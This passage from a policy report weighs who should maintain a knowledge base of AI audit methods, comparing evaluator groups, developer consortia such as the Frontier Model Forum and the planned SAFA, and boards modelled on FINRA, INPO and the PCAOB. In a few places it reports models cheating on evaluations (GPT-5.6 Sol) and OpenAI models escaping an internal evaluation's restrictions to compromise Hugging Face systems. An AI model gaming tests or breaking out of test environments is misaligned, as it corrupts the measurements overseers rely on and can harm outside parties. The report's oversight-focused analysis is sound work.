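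Other Forum members have looser rules. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, assesses others for free, and discloses the arrangement in each public report. AVERI accepts donations from several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier developers, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credits. Brundage says that no donor provides most of AVERI's money. METR would refuse some of the donations AVERI accepts, but it carries out many evaluations, while AVERI does little auditing. If the Forum maintained the knowledge base, it would need one funding rule for everyone who voted on it, and some members would probably have to change their practice or give up their vote.

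### Evaluators as their own rule-makers

The accountants who ran the Accounting Principles Board had paying clients. METR has no paying clients among the developers, and the Forum's members answer more to donors than to customers. But they still have an interest in the rules for evaluators, because those rules determine whose work counts as credible.

The Forum's letter says, for example, that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. This is sensible because a firm that also sold consulting to a developer would be reluctant to upset its client. But it would also exclude many accounting and consulting firms that might compete with the Forum's members, most of which are nonprofits. Similarly, a long look-back period for past employment would especially burden groups that hire from developers. A committee of evaluators might reach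 the right answer on both questions, but outsiders would have reason to doubt its impartiality.

Rules on access can also favour established groups. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have enough access for others to assess, and doesn't cover whether other evaluators could get it. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of AI institutes. In the African projects, researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing and models. No project that controlled the design of an evaluation but not the infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show that it ran the models.

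The researchers chose this small sample from well-documented projects, and it doesn't cover the Forum, but it is still a warning for a maintainer whose founders are mostly American. If only groups with close ties to developers can meet the rules, those groups will also write most of the next version, and everyone else will contribute examples to a record they don't control.

The Forum could reduce these conflicts by adopting a rule that Bak-Coleman cites from American heart associations. Members of their guideline panels who have a relevant company tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could then explain how the time horizon works and leave the vote to others. It would be hard to find enough voters without ties to the question or to each other. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence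 Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI. Voters from universities, civil society and countries without frontier developers would help, but they would need paid technical staff to check what the evaluators told them.

A nonprofit maintainer would have acted fastest on GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR found the cheating and published all three time horizons itself. But METR would then have been revising the rule for its own measure, using evidence OpenAI had a legal right to keep out of the report. The Forum's other members could have voted without METR, though they would have had to trust its account of logs they had not read.

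## Developer consortia as maintainers

Developers already have the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's review. They could maintain the knowledge base through a consortium, an organisation that competing companies fund and run together. One such consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, has existed since 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set standards for model testing and for auditors.

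### What developers would bring

A developer can run a suspect test on models that nobody outside the company has seen, read the full logs and compare several versions of the same model. An outside maintainer has to ask for this access. Developers also hold the records of what goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI was in the best position to see how its test environment had failed.

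Companies may also tell each other things they would not publish. Suppose one developer finds that its model can read the hidden answers to a popular hacking test. A public warning would teach others the trick, while silence would leave rival companies relying on an invalid score. Sharing the finding privately among the companies' security staff would avoid both problems.

Developers could easily afford the work. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, which would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. One per cent of a $1 billion research budget would equal the entire $10 million that CAISI receives in a year.

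Developers also have a reason to want good methods. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* links the industry's support for a common testing body to the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which showed that the US government could shut down a leading model overnight. A company could more easily persuade officials that its model was safe if they trusted a shared set of tests. Each company also has some interest in its rivals' testing, because an accident at one could bring restrictions on all.

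### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. The Forum is a nonprofit with its own staff, but its member companies fund it and supply its board, so they have the final say over its work. It also helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers and began in 2023 with more than $10 million from the founding companies and philanthropists.

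In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people who try to misuse or attack them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The agreement already gives developers, but not auditors, some of what a restricted annex would provide. An outside auditor could therefore rely on a test that several developers already know is broken.

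The Forum publishes other guidance openly. Its 2025 report on third-party assessments treats them as a complement to a developer's own tests and discusses how to choose assessors and protect sensitive information. Reports like this describe emerging practice, and members don't have to follow them. The Forum could extend them into numbered test procedures with a public log of changes, but it would also need a way to make members report embarrassing faults.

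### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body, a US organisation under federal oversight modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. The new body would develop ways to assess models and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security (ITPro, *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*).

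At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most board seats, with the rest going to representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis expected industry funding to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. He also wanted the body to update its benchmarks regularly, as a maintainer must.

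The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI gave Hassabis's plan varying degrees of support within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Six days after Hassabis published his plan, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was itself considering an independent regulator with industry input.

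Federal support did not follow. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry first.

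Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings since July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without government support, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working on one with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then Hassabis had given up running Google's AI work. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

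Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The name SAFA was tentative. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the planned tasks: supporting outside groups that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting incidents, defining what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, and setting qualifications for independent auditors.

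SAFA would therefore combine much of a maintainer's work with an accreditor's. It might also test models itself, because some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test them thoroughly. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their lists.

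SAFA may not exist yet. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but by early December neither the three companies nor an established outlet appeared to have confirmed it. Most of what is known about its design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The three companies also don't always act together. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI signed an international declaration that commits companies to common technical standards, but Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

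### The agency behind FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, and its member firms fund it. It took its present form in 2007, but the legal arrangement dates from 1938, when Congress let brokers regulate themselves under the oversight of the SEC, the federal securities regulator.

The SEC supervises almost everything that FINRA does. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA punishes may appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC inspects FINRA and can remove its directors or cancel its registration. Firms can't avoid FINRA's oversight by resigning, since federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong. FINRA's by-laws give public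 members more board seats than industry members.

The route for routine changes would suit a living knowledge base. A maintainer could correct a faulty test immediately, and an agency could step in afterwards if the correction seemed to favour a developer.

Even under this supervision, FINRA has a mixed record. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study shows that many firms will hire people whose misconduct is on the public record, though it can't show whether a government agency alone would have done better. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues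 from the history of financial regulation that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The three AI companies reportedly plan to copy FINRA's industry-run structure without a government overseer like the SEC. No agency could reject a lenient SAFA rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated, and a company that disliked a strict rule could leave.

Hassabis's second stage, in which developers must pass the tests, would also raise a constitutional question. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on it by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Frazier thinks existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models. US courts have generally let private bodies help regulate an industry when a public agency supervises them. In 2024 a federal appeals court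 barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A compulsory SAFA would probably need a similar supervisor, while a voluntary one would avoid most of the problem because it couldn't compel anyone.

### How nuclear operators check each other

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had urged the industry to set and police its own safety standards. The utilities also feared that another accident at any plant could lead to closures across the industry.

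INPO works mainly through peer review. About every two years, it sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks to watch control-room crews, inspect equipment and read records. The team includes engineers and operators from other utilities, who know what to look for because they do the same work, and who take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it discusses them at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where any executive with a badly rated plant has to face the others.

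A bad rating also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also gives utilities a financial interest in each other's safety. If compensation for an accident exceeds the reactor owner's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor.

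The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, stations inspectors at them and can order them to shut. In his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees found that INPO depended on this power. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

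US nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably helped, but its effect is hard to measure because every US nuclear utility belonged to it, which leaves researchers no outside group for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked later deregulation and mergers to a 10 per cent improvement in plants' operating performance. INPO's reviews could also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

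The chemical industry allows a better comparison because some companies stayed out of its programme. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles, at first without outside checks or explicit penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution records of members and non-members. They found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. This is only one programme, but it shared features with a voluntary AI consortium that can't punish anyone.

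### Which conditions hold in AI

| Condition | Brokers (FINRA) | Nuclear utilities (INPO) | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency behind the self-regulator | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | NRC can shut a plant | No US agency with a comparable role; the EU AI Office can fine developers |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary, but every utility joined | Voluntary, and some developers may stay out |
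| Cost of a bad result | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | No penalty set out for SAFA |
| Payment for others' failures | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokers | Yes, after a major accident | No comparable fund |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak in 1979, when most had regional monopolies | Strong |

Developers share the risk that one company's accident will turn the public or the government against all of them. This gives them a common motive to prevent disasters, but less reason to be strict about a particular test that one of them is about to fail. Nuclear utilities had the same motive when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, but the institute still needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

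Competition makes honest peer review harder. A utility lost few if any customers by showing another utility how it maintained its pumps, but an engineer from Google who read Anthropic's test logs might learn how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its cuts to METR's review. A consortium could have its own staff read the logs instead but would lose much of the expertise that peer reviewers bring.

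INPO's secrecy would also cause trouble in an audit knowledge base, because auditors can't stop using a faulty method until somebody tells them about the fault. At nuclear plants, confidential ratings encourage candor, and the people who must fix a problem already know about it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

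US lawmakers may supply some of the missing conditions. *United States* (Tam) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The federal bills on independent audits and incident reporting had not passed by late November. That month, a report commissioned by California's governor called for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). With that power, California could do for a consortium part of what the NRC did for INPO, but only if officials could see the consortium's findings.

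### The audited as authors of the audit

Companies don't usually write the criteria that their auditors apply, but a consortium's members would decide which tests count, how to score them and when to withdraw a method. Each choice could determine whether their own models appear dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews. Some of that benefit would disappear if the assessors had to follow the developers' rules.

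This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but also that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper open models threaten their business. An engineer who sincerely thinks a test is too harsh may be right, but an employer with an expensive model to sell will find the argument easy to accept.

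The companies can answer that they have asked for tougher oversight than they now have. Hassabis proposed an independent majority on the board and eventual compulsion. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce, review developers regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called again for tighter rules on 30 November, pointing to their decisions to pause testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards.

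These positions would work against a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny. But Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, and would let the government block a model only through a federal judge and only for very severe risks. An independent board majority would help more if the companies could not choose or remove the independent members. SAFA has not announced who would be able to do so.

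### Rivals, newcomers and competition law

SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will create a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum worried instead that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by creating another organisation.

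Hassabis proposed exempting start-ups and academic models from the tests. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the charge that large companies want regulation to hold back smaller ones. The exemption spares small developers the cost of the tests, but it gives them no influence over tests they may face later. For instance, a rule that assumes a developer can monitor every user would count against any model that people can download and run themselves. Hassabis also proposed board seats for open-source representatives, which would help if those members had votes and the time to use them.

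US courts have punished companies that used safety standards against rivals. In the 1970s an executive of a boiler-parts maker helped draft a question to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and its committee's answer. His company's sales staff then used the answer to tell customers that a competitor's device was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. In another dispute, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit, which failed by four votes. The court ruled in 1988 that the campaign had no automatic immunity from antitrust law.

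An entry in the knowledge base could have a similar effect if auditors and customers treated it as authoritative. SAFA could reduce the legal risk by admitting all affected developers, balancing their votes with those of outsiders and allowing appeals. A 2004 US law limits damages against standards bodies with such procedures but does not protect the companies that take part.

Sharing information about a fault in a test is unlikely to alarm competition authorities, who worry more about rivals that agree on prices or hold back products. Hassabis's body could also have coordinated a slowdown in development, but a private agreement to do that would carry much more legal risk. Courts have sometimes shielded financial firms from antitrust claims because the SEC supervised the conduct, so the loss of federal oversight may also have weakened SAFA's legal protection. A consortium that maintained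 the knowledge base should leave decisions about the pace of development to others.

If SAFA had existed in June 2026, OpenAI could have immediately shown it the logs of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and Google and Anthropic could have checked their own models for the same behaviour. But the three companies might then also have chosen the rule for scoring their own models' cheating, and that choice could move an estimate from about 11 hours to over 270 hours.

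Developer consortia could keep exchanging evidence but let an outside maintainer decide what to change in the knowledge base. Each developer would report faulty tests to the consortium, which would have to pass every report to the maintainer by a fixed deadline. The maintainer would tell auditors what it had changed and put the most dangerous details in the restricted annex. Without a law or a binding contract, though, a developer could still withhold the faults that would embarrass it most.

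## A separate audit standards board as maintainer

The outside maintainer could also be a new board. Some researchers propose one whose main job would be to write and revise the rules for AI audits, because the existing candidates all have other commitments or constraints that could interfere with the work. Governments change their priorities, standards bodies need many votes, professional auditors have clients, evaluators defend their own tests, and developers have models to sell.

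They draw on the two American bodies that took over rule-making from the accountants' own association. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting rules, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for a new board. It distinguishes standards for AI systems, which specify how developers must make a system behave, from audit standards, which specify how auditors must check it. An audit in this sense establishes facts. A financial auditor may report that a company owes more than it owns, and lenders then decide what to do about it. Similarly, an AI auditor may report that a model can help with a cyberattack, and lawmakers then decide whether that is acceptable.

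### Why fixed standards fail

Manheim and colleagues think publishing more audit standards can do harm. Academics, companies and regulators have already produced overlapping proposals, and nobody has the authority to say which are obsolete. The knowledge base's maintainer would need that authority to withdraw a method.

They give several reasons why a standard for AI goes out of date quickly. Within about a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to read and produce images, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have been inadequate. Larger models can also gain abilities that nobody predicted, and people find new uses for existing models. In early 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which the developer's internal audits had not tested for.

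An unchanged model can pose new risks when other technology improves. For example, a model that writes code may pose no biological risk until someone builds better software for designing organisms. The maintainer would therefore have to follow other fields as well as AI, and reopen an entry even when no auditor had reported a fault in the test.

Fixed limits can also discourage improvement. If a rule sets a maximum score for bias and reducing bias costs money, developers have a reason to stop just below the maximum. Readers then learn little from the rule about which systems are better.

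These arguments are strong for test procedures and weaker for slow-moving matters such as record-keeping. They also don't prove that a new board would be faster than ISO, which must already review its standards. If the board used ISO's consensus rules, it would have the same delays.

### A board that answers questions

Manheim and colleagues want the board to give guidance continuously. FASB receives questions when companies invent new kinds of transaction, and the US workplace safety regulator writes letters explaining how an old rule applies to a new case. An AI audit board could likewise answer an auditor who doesn't know how to score a run in which the model cheated, and publish the answer.

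They prefer to combine broad principles with more detailed rules. For example, a principle might require auditors to disclose any choice that greatly changes a result, and a rule might specify the current scoring method. If the method failed, auditors could still follow the principle until the board replaced the rule.

The board's scope would include the AI system, the company's governance and how customers use the system. A model that designs dental implants, for instance, would need stricter checks than one that designs objects for a video game. Auditors would also survey a developer's employees about safety and examine how managers handled internal warnings. A new board that took on all of this at once would probably be slow at everything, so it would do better to start with tests of frontier models.

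Two of the proposed rules would help a knowledge base directly. Auditors would have to report safety failures even if the developer corrected them before release, so others could learn from them. Developers and auditors would also have to publish their confidentiality agreements, so readers would know what the auditor was not free to say.

The proposal is less consistent about the board's power. Manheim and colleagues write that audits should provide transparency and leave requirements to lawmakers, but they also want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before development or release can continue. A board that could stop a release would be a regulator, so as a maintainer it would have the same drawbacks as the EU AI Office. The board could maintain the knowledge base without this power.

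*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) described a board of people "actively building auditing systems and performing audits". In the 2025 version, members assist auditors instead of performing audits, which would reduce the risk that they judge their own methods. Neither version settles how to fund or govern the board. Manheim and colleagues leave these decisions to a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies, so the hardest decisions fall to groups with a large interest in the result. They also concede that a board would not by itself prevent capture.

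### Two more detailed designs

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set minimum standards for auditors of frontier developers, accredit them and check their work. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether both reached the same conclusion. A government would approve the standards, but the body could pay staff more than a government department could.

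The new body would also define how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues sketch four levels. The lowest matches the best current practice. The highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer, which they say is not yet technically possible. They want the new body to turn these sketches into exact requirements.

Several governments would be able to appoint and remove board members, so no single government would control the board. Many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. These safeguards address two of the main worries about a maintainer, but requiring several governments to approve each revision could undo part of the benefit, because every revision would have to wait for the slowest government. The governments could instead approve the broad principles and let the board change test methods on its own.

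The third proposal, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), would place a smaller group inside the European Union's existing institutions. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues chose the EU because it was then the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. The taskforce would update evaluation standards about every twelve months, or sooner if experts raised an alert. It would also vet outside evaluators and check tests run by developers, evaluators and the EU's AI Office.

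Paskov and colleagues want the standards to promote four qualities. A result should be true under the test conditions and help predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. Another team should be able to repeat the test, and to run it on different equipment without much extra engineering. Developers would commit to providing the taskforce with documents and versions of models without safeguards, and to letting it train those models further.

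The taskforce could sit under either of two bodies that the EU AI Act created. The Scientific Panel requires its members to be independent of AI companies. The Advisory Forum can include industry experts and has a permanent seat for CEN, which would help the taskforce pass its work to formal standards committees. The Scientific Panel is the safer choice for decisions about test methods, and company engineers could still give it evidence. But under either body, the taskforce would check the AI Office's evaluations from within a system that the Commission runs. The EU doesn't appear to have set up the taskforce.

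| | Manheim and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Paskov and colleagues | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Guidance for auditors | Standards, accreditation and checks on auditors | Evaluation standards and vetting of evaluators | Standards for and inspections of listed companies' auditors |
| Sanctions | Left open | Fine auditors, refer cases or withdraw accreditation | Refuse to approve an evaluator | Fine, suspend or bar auditors |
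| Members | People who develop audit methods, with help from regulators and industry | Many from outside AI and auditing, appointed by several governments | Experts from universities, civil society, evaluators and government | Five full-time members, appointed by the US securities regulator |
| Funding | Left open | Several different sources | No detailed plan | Compulsory levy |

Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed taskforce might be unable to match industry salaries or might become too bureaucratic to keep up. They also warn that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators, and that official standards could make people think the risks were under control. A board with more power would face the same dangers.

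### How the PCAOB works

Before the PCAOB existed, accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Then the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. In July 2002, after another large fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB.

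The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority. Members work full-time and may not take a share of an accounting firm's profits. The PCAOB doesn't follow government pay scales, and its chair used to earn more than $600,000 a year.

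A levy pays for nearly all of the PCAOB's work. Listed companies contribute in proportion to their market value, and the smallest pay nothing. In 2010 Congress gave the PCAOB authority over the auditors of brokers, and larger brokers began to pay a share based on their capital. Companies can hardly refuse to pay, because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a listed company whose payment is overdue. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB has no financial incentive to punish firms. Its budget for 2025 was about $400 million.

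The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also gave FASB a levy to replace the voluntary contributions it had relied on. FASB may be the better model for a maintainer, because it writes accounting rules but does not inspect anyone. Either levy would be harder to copy for frontier AI, because thousands of companies share the American levies, while a handful of developers would pay most of an AI levy and could jointly lobby to reduce it.

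The PCAOB has been slow to update its standards despite its secure funding. In April 2003 it adopted the accountants' existing standards as a temporary measure, and some remained in force for more than twenty years. It didn't replace the standards on an auditor's basic responsibilities until 2024. Its 2004 standard on companies' internal financial controls drew complaints about cost almost immediately, and the board took three years to replace it.

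PCAOB staff can act sooner by issuing alerts that explain how existing standards apply to a new problem. In July 2006, for example, they published advice on the backdating of executives' stock options, a few months after newspapers exposed the practice. An AI board would need a similar procedure for urgent faults and a deadline for its members to confirm or withdraw the staff's advice.

### What inspections achieved

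The PCAOB inspects firms that audit listed companies at least every three years, and every year if they have more than 100 such clients. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the staff. An AI audit board that did this could see the same method fail at several firms and then correct it for everyone.

But an inspector that can punish auditors may hear less from them. An auditor who has relied on a faulty test for a year has little reason to report it to the body that accredits auditors. US aviation deals with a similar problem by having NASA collect confidential reports of mistakes for the aviation regulator. An AI board could have a separate office collect fault reports and promise not to discipline auditors who come forward promptly.

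PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures don't show whether inspections work. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the figures are not failure rates for all audits, and stricter inspectors would also find more faults.

Better evidence comes from comparing auditors who faced inspections with auditors who did not. Some countries barred PCAOB inspectors, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux to make this comparison in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to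 profit announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Together these studies make it likely that inspections improved audits. They provide less evidence about whether a separate board writes better standards, and standard-setting is the part of the PCAOB's work closest to maintaining a knowledge base. Brundage and colleagues note that inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who follow procedures mechanically and may miss larger problems. Firms can also game inspections, as when KPMG staff obtained leaked lists of audits due for review.

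### The politics of the PCAOB

The PCAOB's first chair, William Webster, resigned before the board's first meeting, after reports about his role on the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. In April 2003, nine months after Congress created the board, the SEC declared it ready to carry out its duties. An AI board would need at least that long, and its supporters would first have to get a law passed.

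Congress originally protected board members from dismissal except for serious faults. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because the SEC's commissioners were also assumed to be protected, which left the president with too little control. The SEC has since replaced most or all of the board after each change of president. It installed a new board in 2018, removed the chair in 2021 and replaced most of the members soon afterwards, and appointed a new chair and three other new members in early 2026.

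In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB. In May the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC and ended the levy. Supporters of the change said the two bodies duplicated each other's work. The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and its parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that the provision didn't qualify. Senators dropped it, and the final law left the PCAOB in place.

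The PCAOB survived because of a procedural rule, and supporters of abolition could try again with an ordinary bill. Meanwhile, the SEC has cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent and sharply reduced its members' pay. A levy protects a board from the companies that pay it, but not much from the legislature that imposed it. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint members, which would make a sudden takeover harder as long as no single government controlled the board's funding.

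### Private verifiers instead of one board

Some people think no single institution should decide how to audit AI. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments specify the results they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom has a similar plan for independent verification organisations. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes both plans and rejects the approach.

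Under Fathom's plan, a developer could choose to have a licensed verifier certify its models and would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. The government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to secure the required results. Hadfield and Clark would also let private regulators penalise developers, a power that Scholl says is missing from Fathom's plan.

A knowledge base could benefit from competing verifiers, because they could try different scoring rules and copy the one that worked best. If a single board chose a bad rule, every auditor would repeat the mistake. A company would also have to influence many verifiers instead of one board. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says the arrangement would also separate technical facts from political decisions.

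Scholl replies that verifiers would compete for the developers' business, so a strict verifier would lose clients to a faster and cheaper one, as happened among the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He also doubts that penalties would be large enough, citing accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of only $745,000. Evaluators have also told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they had to be careful because they wanted developers to "let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

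Fathom's plan does address this, since losing a licence would put a verifier out of business. Scholl responds that the rating agencies also had government approval, and that the penalties for their mistakes came years later and didn't threaten any agency's survival. The problem is worse for rare disasters. A government can't judge verifiers by how many AI catastrophes their clients have caused, because it hopes there will be none.

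A regulator that licensed verifiers would have to judge their methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very difficult to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. The regulator would need an up-to-date record of which tests work before deciding that a verifier's tests were too weak. Someone would therefore still need to maintain at least the minimum methods, though licensed verifiers could compete to improve on them.

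Scholl is less convincing about random assignment. He accepts that it would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier but says it would also remove the competition meant to improve the methods. Verifiers could still compete for licences if officials compared their work, for example by asking a second verifier to repeat an audit. They would then try to satisfy those officials rather than the developer.

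### What California has assigned

California's new law shows that a system of private verifiers can still need public standards. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The January 2026 version would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission and independent verification organisations. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks that a system obeys state law.

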